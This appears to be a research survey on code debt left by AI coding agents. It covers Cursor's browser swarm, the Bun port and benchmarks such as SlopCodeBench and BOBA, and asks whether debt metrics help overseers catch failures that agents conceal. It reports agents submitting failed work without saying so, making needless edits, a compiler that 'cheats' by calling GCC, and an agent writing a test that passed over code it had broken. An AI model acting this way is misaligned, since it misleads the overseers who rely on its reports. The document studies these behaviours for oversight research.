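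So debt built up quickly enough in ordinary work that these teams planned for it. Their cleanup also makes the final code harder to interpret, because a cleanup agent can delete a file like `parser_v2.py` without checking why it was there. Low debt in a codebase like OpenAI's may mean only that the cleanup tasks ran recently.

Despite the cleanup, Claude often broke existing features when it added new ones near the end of the compiler project. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration, which builds the program and runs its tests after each change, and stricter rules against commits that broke anything. Carlini still lists frequent breakage among the finished compiler's limitations and thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model, Opus 4.6, could do.

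### The browser and its build record

Lin wrote in a January post that the agents had been "building a web browser from scratch" and that new agents could still make meaningful progress on the code, but did not say outright that the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further, writing on X that it "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Truell's post drew over 6 million views.

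Two days after Lin's post, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 compiler errors and 94 warnings (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The blogger then checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Continuous integration was also failing, but recent pull requests had been merged anyway. The repository had no build instructions and no version marked as known to work.

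Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page appeared with a huge plus icon near the search button, and Willison's blog displayed mostly correctly. JavaScript did not work because the agents had switched it off while they were still writing the engine.

In a Hacker News discussion posted by lumpa, Willison wrote that the project could build the whole time and that critics had mistaken failing continuous integration for code that did not compile. Some of the continuous integration runs had failed because of errors in their own configuration. But such errors cannot explain the failed builds of the 100 commits, because embedding-shapes ran the compiler on those commits directly.

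Lin's February account offers a better explanation. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stall the swarm as many agents tried to fix it. The team therefore allowed small errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon, and Lin concedes that the code was "perhaps rarely completely clean". If new errors arrive as fast as agents fix old ones, the program can almost never compile even though each error is short-lived. The swarm made about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak, so 100 commits could cover as little as six minutes and are weak evidence about the rest of the week. Lin concludes that such a swarm needs a separate branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it for release.

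In the same account, Lin replied that Cursor had never intended the browser for outside use and had expected flaws, but that the result was "almost entirely runnable". On Hacker News, Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, denied that the agents had only connected existing libraries and listed major components that the agents were writing themselves. A critic answered that the browser's rendering loop did not follow web standards. By July, Lin was calling the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

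A standard build command produced compiler errors, which showed that the code did not match the publicity. Embedding-shapes also read some of the code and called it slop, but the errors were sufficient evidence without that judgement. The list of outside libraries contradicted the claim that the program was built "from scratch". It included Taffy, which handles parts of page layout that the agents could have written themselves. Lin blamed the instructions, which had not specified which libraries the agents could use.

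The code debt did contain one accurate clue that the home-grown JavaScript engine was unfinished: the program had a second engine and a switch that disabled JavaScript. Opening a page that relies on JavaScript would have revealed the same thing. Outsiders tested Cursor's claims, not the agents' own work reports, so the episode is evidence about how to check a program and much weaker evidence about what agents conceal.

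*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes then built a rival browser in three days with one Codex agent. The rival can display web pages without any outside Rust packages, and has 20,000 lines of code against about 1.6 million for Cursor's browser. The two projects differ in scope, so the extra code in Cursor's browser is not all waste, but its line count was clearly a poor guide to how much progress the project had made.

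### Ports and new programs

A port can be checked against an original that already works. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, they make over a million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on all platforms, and confirmed by hand that the tests were running. Two agents also reviewed each piece of new code, without seeing the author's reasoning and with instructions to assume the code was wrong.

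Sumner still counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified version of one:

```text
Zig:   assert(insert_stale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks the result. Zig runs both steps in every build. Rust drops the whole line from the version users receive, so Bun stopped adding the file, and live page updates broke in some projects. The line isn't duplicated, unused or tangled, so a debt metric would not have flagged it.

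Another regression did come from leftover code. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the original program calculated how much space to reserve for it. The agent instead used a fixed value of 64, which it described in a comment as a placeholder until a later phase of the port. Nobody replaced it. The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, real projects exceeded it, and Bun crashed. This is the clearest case in these accounts of leftover code that marked unfinished work, and the agent had disclosed it. A search for comments about placeholders could have found the value, but a dead-code tool would not have, because Bun was using it.

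Reviewers can also use the original program as a baseline for debt, by asking why the new version contains something the old one did not. They need more than line totals to find out. When Cursor's agents moved the company's own editor from Solid to React, two toolkits for building interfaces, they added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000. The 73,000 extra lines could be old code that the agents should have deleted, or React may have needed more code.

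New programs have no original to compare against, but some have a close substitute. Carlini's agents all got stuck on the same bugs while trying to compile Linux, so Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by giving some of those files back to GCC. The comparison also made it hard to miss that Claude's compiler couldn't make the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors small enough. The limit is 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version was over 60. The finished compiler calls GCC for that step, and Carlini says plainly that Claude "cheats" there. The workaround appears in the code as a call to another program, not as duplicate or dead code.

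For SQLite, the hidden tests compared the results of millions of queries with known answers, which covered only part of what a database does. The code Cursor published comes from a separate run that used only Opus 4.8 and that the company graded only informally. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) found that this code had about 200,000 lines and 5,650 tests, but no command-line tool, no interface for C programs, and no locks to coordinate separate programs using the same database. Debt metrics don't count missing features like these because there is no code to measure.

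OpenAI's product had no original program to match and no fixed outside specification. Codex wrote the tests along with the code, and people did not have to review its changes. Hundreds of internal users reported bugs, and the team turned their reports into new rules and tools. A debt metric might be most useful in a project like this, because an overseer has little else to compare the code with. The team keeps quality grades for each part of the product, but background Codex tasks update them.

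## Experiments in which agents extend their own code

Researchers can rerun work on smaller programs with a different prompt to see what changes, which they can't do with a week-long browser project. They can also check each result with hidden tests. In two of the benchmarks below, agents receive one request after another for the same codebase and have to build on what they wrote earlier. In two others, agents start from code written by people, and the right answer, known in advance, is either to delete certain lines or to change nothing.

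### A program that grows in stages

The May 2026 version of *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the code it left at the previous one, but no record of the earlier session. If the agent abandoned a replacement for some of its code at the second checkpoint, it would find the abandoned code at the third with nothing to explain it.

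In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only finds text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python into every function at the start will have to rework those functions at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The specifications describe only inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the code's structure and has to build on that choice at later checkpoints.

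The researchers ran 15 models with a basic prompt that asked only for a program that fully meets the specification. A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes every hidden test, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 solved the most, 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no model solved a whole problem. Scores were low partly because one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. Counting only the new tests at each checkpoint, GPT 5.5 solved 28.1%. Counting only the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows explicitly, it solved 66.8%. The paper's text gives the highest core score, 67.3%, to Opus 4.5, but the results table lists that score for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for Opus 4.5.

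### How the two metrics work

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few tangled functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function, or roughly one plus its number of branches and loops. Verbosity measures wasteful and repeated lines.

```text
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

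erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10
            ÷ mass of all functions

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a clone
            ÷ all lines
```

Take an invented program of 50 lines:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `check_rules` | 6 | 16 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| `main` | 14 | 25 | 14 × 5 = 70 |

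Only `main` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70. Suppose an agent adds a feature that needs four more branches, and that it could pass the same tests with either of two versions. If it puts the branches in `main`, along with 11 more lines, that function's mass rises to 18 × 6 = 108 and erosion rises to 108 ÷ 138 = 0.78. If it writes a separate 12-line function with a complexity of 5, erosion falls to about 0.60.

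To measure verbosity, Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules that match wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity is the fraction of lines that the rules flag or that belong to clones. Suppose the rules flag 8 of the 50 lines, 10 lines belong to clones, and 3 lines fall in both groups. That makes 15 different lines, so verbosity is 15/50, or 0.30.

The cut-off at 10 means that erosion can change abruptly. Splitting `main` into two functions with a complexity of 8 or less would take the score from 0.70 to zero. Neither formula detects dead code. An unused `parser_v2.py`, like the one in the invented parser example, would raise erosion if its functions were complex. If they were short and simple, it would add mass only below the cut-off, which would lower erosion and make the program look healthier.

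### Agents' programs and human repositories

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%, where a run is one model working through one problem. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the growth in verbosity came from structural duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

In a problem called forge, which asks for a command-line resource manager, Opus 4.7's `main` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity from 13 to 92. The first version read its command-line options with argparse, a standard Python module. The last version handles each of seven options with its own pair of branches, along these lines:

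```python
elif tok == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]; i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]; i += 1
```

One helper function could have replaced all seven pairs. The argparse code is gone from the final program, so someone who read only that program would not know that the agent had used another approach, or whether that approach had failed.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same metrics for 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

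| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The agents' code is about twice as bad as the human projects' code on both erosion and verbosity. Erosion in the human projects varies little with popularity, averaging between 0.32 and 0.37 in every group. But verbosity rises almost as often in human projects as in agents' programs, so a rise is weak evidence of anything particular to agents.

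The growth rates are harder to compare because the steps differ. An agent's step adds a set of features to a small, new program, while a human step is the gap between two sampled commits, which might be an afternoon or a year. The human projects may also contain some AI-written code. In 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, median erosion rose by 0.014 and median verbosity by 0.002. The paper describes this shift as far smaller than what an agent adds at a single checkpoint. That is true of verbosity, but the rise in erosion is about half of what an agent adds.

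A high verbosity score can also have an ordinary explanation. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models.

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (2026), which used chains of dependent pull requests, also found that agents' code had more cognitive complexity and technical debt than human developers' code, even when the agents resolved the issues. The evidence that debt builds up in agents' code is therefore fairly strong, but whether that debt indicates failure is a separate question.

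### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two longer prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as abnormal defensive checks and oversized functions. The "plan-first" prompt is an instruction to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy the code.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
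| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

The abstract describes a reduction of up to a third, which matches the results for verbosity. Erosion fell further with the anti-slop prompt, by 34% to 57% in the table's averages. In most cases, the code started cleaner but then got worse at about the same rate as before. Only GPT 5.4's code with the anti-slop prompt improved between the first checkpoint and the last. Giving the agent complexity reports while it works seems to help more than giving it instructions in advance. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), such reports kept a version of the erosion measure at or below 0.022 at every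 checkpoint.

GPT 5.5 solved 29 checkpoints with the basic prompt and 18 with the anti-slop prompt, although erosion was less than half as high with the anti-slop prompt. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the difference between the runs may be chance. An overseer choosing between the two runs by erosion would have picked the one that solved 11 fewer checkpoints. A few lines of instructions can lower erosion this much without making the program any more correct, so a low erosion score may only reflect the prompt.

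### Whether the metrics track failure

If messy code were a sign of failure, the models with the most eroded code should solve the fewest checkpoints. A rough check using the results table for the 15 models gives a rank correlation of −0.24 between erosion and checkpoints solved, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites and 0 that they are unrelated. The same calculation for verbosity gives −0.23. The paper does not report these correlations, which were calculated from its table.

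With only 15 models, the correlation would have to be about twice as strong to be distinguishable from chance. It also depends on GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5, which have the least eroded code and good solve rates. Without those two models, the correlation is +0.13.

Results from newer models don't support treating erosion as a sign of failure either. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page lists 34 runs, including ten by seven models released after those in the paper. GPT-6 Astra leads with 16.3% of checkpoints solved and an erosion of 0.56. The next best, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort, solved 15.3% and has the highest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.79. Across the ten newer runs, the rank correlation between erosion and checkpoints solved is +0.41, so runs with more erosion tended to solve slightly more. This correlation could be due to chance, especially since the solve rates are all within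 about four percentage points of one another. The leaderboard also doesn't list the prompt used for each run, and some of its older rows match runs from the prompt trial, so a low erosion score there may come from special instructions.

Three of the newer models ran at two levels of effort:

| Model | Erosion, medium effort | Erosion, extra-high effort | Solved, medium | Solved, extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
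| GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 | 0.56 | 14.8% | 16.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 14.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.79 | 0.75 | 15.3% | 13.3% |

More effort went with less eroded code every time, but two of the three models solved fewer checkpoints.

Even a strong correlation between a metric and failure across models would not help someone who is watching a single run. Suppose a strong model always writes code with an erosion of 0.5 and solves eight checkpoints out of ten, while a weak model always writes code at 0.7 and solves four. Across the two models, higher erosion goes with more failures. But someone watching only the weak model sees 0.7 at every checkpoint and can't tell from it which six will fail. A metric could also rise before each failure in every run and still show no correlation across models, if some of them simply have a messier style.

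The paper has one analysis that comes closer to the overseer's situation. It relates each metric at one checkpoint to the share of tests passed, and the cost, at the next:

| Metric | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of cloned lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
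| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has almost no relation to the next pass rate. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the formula, and the strongest correlation was −0.136. A plain count of lines correlated more strongly than any of them. But programs get longer as a problem goes on, and later checkpoints are harder, so the line count may mostly reflect how far along the run is. The paper reports no adjustment for this or for differences between models.

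The metrics are somewhat better at predicting cost, as the definition of debt would suggest. Testing whether poor code also causes later failures would require experiments that deliberately vary the code. The results also don't show whether agents conceal failures, because SlopCodeBench scores only the programs and not the agents' closing messages. A failure that the agent admitted counts the same as one it did not mention.

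### Rewriting functions that already exist

Ma and colleagues designed the RepoReuse benchmark to study what happens before an agent writes a duplicate. It has 75 series of five requests, set in five established Python libraries. A language model picks existing functions in a library, then writes a request that they would help fulfil and a reference solution that calls them. From the second request on, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier requests. The requests never name the library's functions, so the agent has to find them.

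For each function that the reference solution calls, Ma and colleagues check whether the agent read at least one line of it while working on the request (recall) and whether the agent's new code calls it (reuse). A third measure looks for rewrites. Say an earlier function, `monthly_report`, calls five others:

```text
monthly_report calls:  open_db, load_orders, convert_currency,
                       sum_by_month, format_table

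new function calls:    open_db, load_orders, convert_currency,
                       sum_by_month
```

The new function doesn't call `monthly_report`, but it calls four of the same five functions. That meets the 80% threshold for a rewrite, even if a clone detector would find no matching text in the two. The rule covers only functions that call at least three others, so it misses rewrites of simpler ones. It also treats the reference solution as the standard, though another good solution might not need the same functions.

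Ma and colleagues tested four models, each with two sets of agent software. On average, the agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions at the first request and 35.4% at the fifth. Yet their reuse of library functions fell only from 64.5% to 61.2%, averaged over the eight combinations of model and software. The researchers think that agents take the calls from their own earlier code without looking at the functions again.

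Agents' reuse of functions they had written themselves fell from 83.9% at the second request to 69.1% at the fifth. They could still find the code, as every combination of model and software read at least 98.9% of these functions. But one line counts as reading, so the high reading rate shows only that the agents opened the right files, not that they studied them.

The researchers tested whether agents rewrite code because they know too little about it. They varied what one agent, Qwen3.7-plus in the OpenCode software, learned about its earlier work, while keeping the code in the repository.

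| What the request included | Reuse of own functions | Series with a rewrite by the fifth request | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier work | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A list of earlier functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Full source code of earlier work | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

Providing the full source led to no more reuse than providing nothing. A short list of functions more than doubled reuse, but only the list came with encouragement to use them. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the compact format from that of the encouragement. It also covered only one model, which is weak by this benchmark's standards.

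An agent might also bypass an earlier function because it doesn't work. Qwen passed all the tests on only about 30% of requests, so much of its earlier code was faulty, and a rewrite could be a repair it didn't report. If that were the main reason, though, giving the agent a list of functions should have made little difference to reuse. The agent resolved the same share of requests with the list as with no information, so its earlier code was probably about as faulty in both cases, yet it reused more than twice as much with the list.

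Much duplication therefore seems to come from the agent's default habits. The agent can see a working function but writes another because nothing in the request steers it toward reusing the first. In the blog post *agent copy pasta*, Orlanski describes a related habit, calling agents "exceptionally lazy" in how they extend their programs because they don't refactor where they should. Copies made this way can be explained without a failed attempt.

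In the first section's hypothetical 100 runs, finding a duplicate raised the probability of a concealed failure from 10% to about 22%. That example assumed that only 18 of the 90 honest runs contained duplicates. In RepoReuse, about half of all series contain a rewrite by the fifth request. If half of the honest runs contained duplicates, there would be 50 runs with duplicates, 5 of them concealing a failure, and finding a duplicate would leave the probability at 10%.

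Training may contribute to the habit. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, mentions two possible causes. Models trained on people's ratings can earn higher scores by writing longer answers. A popular method for training on tasks with checkable answers also has a bias that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones. The second cause would tie length to failure, but the research behind both concerns the length of answers in general, and the review found no study that tested whether either affects code quality.

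### Deleting code on request

Yuan and colleagues used RepoClean to test how well agents clean up code when asked. For each of a set of popular Python projects, they compared the latest version with versions up to 750 commits older and collected passages that developers had removed without replacing them. They inserted these passages into the latest version and kept the cases where this made at least one working test file fail. Every task has a known solution, because deleting the inserted lines restores the project exactly.

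The 200 tasks come from 34 projects. The obsolete code averages 257 lines in 16 files. The agents do not get the project's history, the file dates or the tests that decide the result, but the prompt tells them plainly that the code contains remnants of an older version and that they should remove them.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Obsolete lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 76.2% |
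| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 14.3% |

A task counts as resolved only if every test file passes. Most models deleted the bulk of the old code and still failed most tasks. Some ran out of time under the one-hour limit per task, but GPT-6 Astra ended all 154 of its unresolved runs with a submission, which fits the definition of a silent miss.

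Leftover code accompanies failure in these runs because the benchmark selects old code that breaks something. An overseer could not easily use this to detect failure, since the models found it very hard to recognise which lines were obsolete. The amount of leftover code is also an unreliable sign of failure. In 12.4% of the 1,201 unresolved runs, the agent had deleted at least 90% of the obsolete lines.

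Agents can also delete the wrong code. In 113 of the tasks, some test files passed before the agent began. The seven models caused at least one of these files to fail in 115 of 791 runs, about one in seven. In 72 of those 115 runs, they also fixed a test file that had been failing, so partial success can hide new damage.

In one case, Kimi K3 was working on explainshell, a program that explains command lines. It deleted a method that the current version still needed, then wrote a test to check that the method was gone. The test passed, but the program was now broken. If Kimi had reported the deletion and the passing test, its report would have matched the record of its work. Neither an audit of the report nor a search for leftover code would catch the mistake.

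Telling the agents which files contained the old code had mixed effects. On a subset of 40 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6 resolved tasks to 11, while DeepSeek went from 8 to 7. Besides finding the old code, an agent evidently has to work out what the rest of the program depends on. An agent that cannot tell whether a function is still needed has a reason to leave it alone when nobody has asked for a cleanup, as a careful programmer might.

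### Editing code that already works

An agent can also add code when there is no problem to solve. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) applied the correct fixes for 200 bug reports from open-source Python projects, then gave agents the old reports. The right response was to leave the program alone, though the agents could add tests or comments without penalty. Such outdated reports are common. The paper cites a study in which duplicates made up as many as 49% of bug reports.

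Five models, tested with their own agent software, made needless changes to the program in 35% to 65% of cases. The wording of the request had a large effect:

| Instruction | Needless edits, Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

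Asking the agents to reproduce the bug did not help unless the prompt also said they could stop there. To find out why, Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. The labels are approximate, as about a fifth disagreed with human labels on a sample. In about a quarter of the runs with needless edits, the agent had recognised that the bug was already fixed and changed the code anyway. In 87% of them, it fixed a similar problem that the bug report did not describe, and in 47% it made an edit that did not change what the program does.

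There was nothing to fix, so the code left by these edits cannot be the remains of a failed fix. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the edits to a bias towards action, which they suspect comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. An agent with that bias would also leave extra checks and small rewrites in successful work.

For 150 bug reports, the researchers then replaced the correct fix with a faulty one written by a weaker model, so the agents should have changed the code. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the instruction that allowed them to leave the code unchanged, the shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The next agent to work on the code thus usually took a failed attempt for a finished repair.

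## Experiments on why later work fails: poor code or unnoticed mistakes

Agents do much worse when they keep building on their own code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) turned parts of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 development goals, many of which depend on earlier ones. Agents scored over 80% when they started each goal from a correct version of the code, but at most 38% when they continued from their own code. They kept adding new features at a fairly steady pace, while more and more of the older features broke.

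Later features could fail because of growing code debt, but they may also fail because they rely on earlier code that never worked, and nobody noticed. Debt metrics could give early warning if debt is the cause, whereas an overseer mainly needs better tests if the cause is unnoticed mistakes. Deng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their agents kept building on all their earlier work, both sound and faulty. Three other experiments from 2026 control what the agent inherits.

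### The same task on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* introduces CodeThread, a method that splits an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. The original task might be a bug report from an established project, with hidden tests that a correct fix must pass. The researchers empty the functions involved, keeping only their names and parameters, and ask an agent to write them again from a description. They keep the result only if it passes every test that the developers' version passed and still fails every test for the unfixed bug. An agent then gets the original bug report and works from one of two starting points:

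```text
human-then-agent:  developers' functions -> agent fixes the bug -> tests
agent-then-agent:  agent's functions     -> agent fixes the bug -> tests
```

The same model does the second step in both cases, so a consistent difference in success should come from who wrote the inherited functions. The researchers tested four models on tasks from four benchmarks, which cover bug fixes, new features and refactoring. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks resolved when a model built on agent code instead of human code.

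| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro (from 45.2% to 32.0%), which has longer tasks that span several files. The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there amounts to two tasks. Averaged over the models, success fell most on refactoring (8.2 points) and least on bug fixes (4.1 points).

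Each model tried each version of a task only once, so some of the differences are chance. In 454 cases, a model succeeded from one starting point (human or agent code) and failed from the other. In 64% of these cases, the successful attempt started from human code. Chance alone would have split the cases about evenly, so agent code does seem to have been a worse base. But in the other 36%, the model succeeded only on agent code, which suggests that many of the differences are just variation between runs.

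### What sets the failures on agent code apart

The researchers then looked for features that distinguish the cases where only the attempt on human code succeeded. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 cases and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature shifts the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed:

```text
log(odds that only the attempt on human code succeeds)
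    = constant
    + b1 × (difference in complexity, agent minus human)
    + b2 × (difference in lines of code, agent minus human)
    + ...
    + b11 × (1 if the agent changed input checks or error handling, else 0)
    + b12 × (success of the other models on the task)
    + adjustments for model and benchmark
```

They report each coefficient b as an odds ratio, e^b, the factor by which the odds change when the feature increases by one unit. A ratio of 1 means no relation, and a ratio above 1 means higher values of the feature are associated with failure on agent code.

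| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited code, agent minus human** | | |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| Lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| **Code after the second step, agent minus human** | | |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.71 | 0.38–1.31 |
| Cognitive complexity | 0.97 | 0.69–1.37 |
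| Halstead volume | 0.93 | 0.69–1.25 |
| Lines of code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| **Other features** | | |
| Overlap in files edited | 0.77 | 0.58–1.01 |
| Overlap in functions edited | 1.22 | 0.93–1.60 |
| Agent changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| Other models' success on the task | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

Halstead volume measures size by counting operators and the values they act on. None of the four metrics for the inherited code is clearly related to the outcome. The one significant static metric, lines of code after the second step, describes the later edit, so an overseer could not have computed it in advance. A long edit may also be a sign that the agent is already struggling.

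This result does not prove that the metrics are useless. The range for cyclomatic complexity is 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. The four metrics also tend to rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The regression leaves out tasks that failed from both starting points. Even with all twelve features, it explains little, with a McFadden R² of 0.069, where 0 would mean that the features add nothing.

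Changes to input checks and error handling are the clearest signal in the inherited code that only the attempt on human code would succeed. If the odds of that outcome were otherwise 3 to 2 (60%), such a change would raise them to about 2.7 to 1 (73%). A language model identified these changes by comparing the two versions of each function. The researchers checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48 on whether there was such a change. Labels from a second language model gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

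For example, the developers' version of the C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot` returns zero when a move fails, which signals the failure to the calling code. The agent's version looks for certain words in the error message and, if it finds them, prints the message and continues. This version passed the existing tests but caused a test for the second step to fail. In another case, the developers' function rejects a call with two lists as arguments, but the agent's version accepts it.

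Liu et al. and GitClear counted similar error-hiding code in real repositories but could not show whether it did harm. Here it sometimes did. These functions are awkward to maintain, so they may count as debt, but they are also unnoticed mistakes because they behave differently from the originals in ways the tests did not catch.

Such changes also explain only some of the failures. The researchers had a language model examine 262 cases where only the attempt on human code succeeded and the agent's functions differed from the human's in more than style. The difference remained unchanged after the second step in 86% of these cases, but the model could trace the failing test to it in only 54 of the 262 (21%). The researchers did not identify what caused the other failures.

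### Chains of twenty requests

An experiment can separate poor code from unnoticed mistakes only if it records which earlier work was correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) does this with BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made and their tests for that change. A language model wrote the request from those tests, which the agent never sees.

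The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with only the request and the repository as the agent last left it. Nobody tells the agent that it is working through a chain. After each submission, a separate system runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but doesn't show the agent the results. The next request follows even if the agent has just submitted a silent miss.

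Ten models attempted every chain eight times. On average they completed 51% of the chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. A chain counts as complete if the final repository passes every hidden test, even if something failed along the way. Only 39% of attempts had no failures.

The same models complete 95% of requests in isolation, but only 66% to 84% of requests within chains. Most of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts a failing test against every later request until the agent repairs it. The agents introduced a new failure at only 8.6% of requests, but about 75% of the tests that failed during a chain were still failing at the end.

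Small failure rates also compound. An agent with a 4% chance of failing at each request has a 44% chance of completing 20 in a row (0.96^20). Cuadron and Gupta found that a constant failure rate per request predicts the share of attempts without any failure to within three percentage points for every model.

The rate of first failures is also evidence about debt, because it should keep climbing if growing debt makes each request harder than the last. Averaged over the ten models in the table, the rate was 3.7% for requests 1 to 5, 5.0% for 6 to 10, 4.8% for 11 to 15 and 5.3% for 16 to 20. Most of the rise comes early, and later requests also have more existing features to break, which could also raise the rate. But these rates cover only chains with no earlier failure, which are probably the easier ones, so they could understate the effect of debt.

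### Who wrote the code and whether it was correct

Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of authorship separately. They gave agents the same request on two versions of a repository, one with the developers' code for all the earlier requests and one with the agent's own. The agent's version had to pass the hidden tests at every step, and the agent could retry until it did. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged 1 point lower on agent code than on human code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The difference was statistically clear for three models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. The difference didn't grow consistently with the number of earlier requests, at least up to 14.

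In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had the agent continue from a silent miss. They gave it the next request as if the previous one had succeeded, and counted only failures of the new request's own tests. For five models, the failure rate was 13 to 24 percentage points higher than after verified work, and 18 points higher on average.

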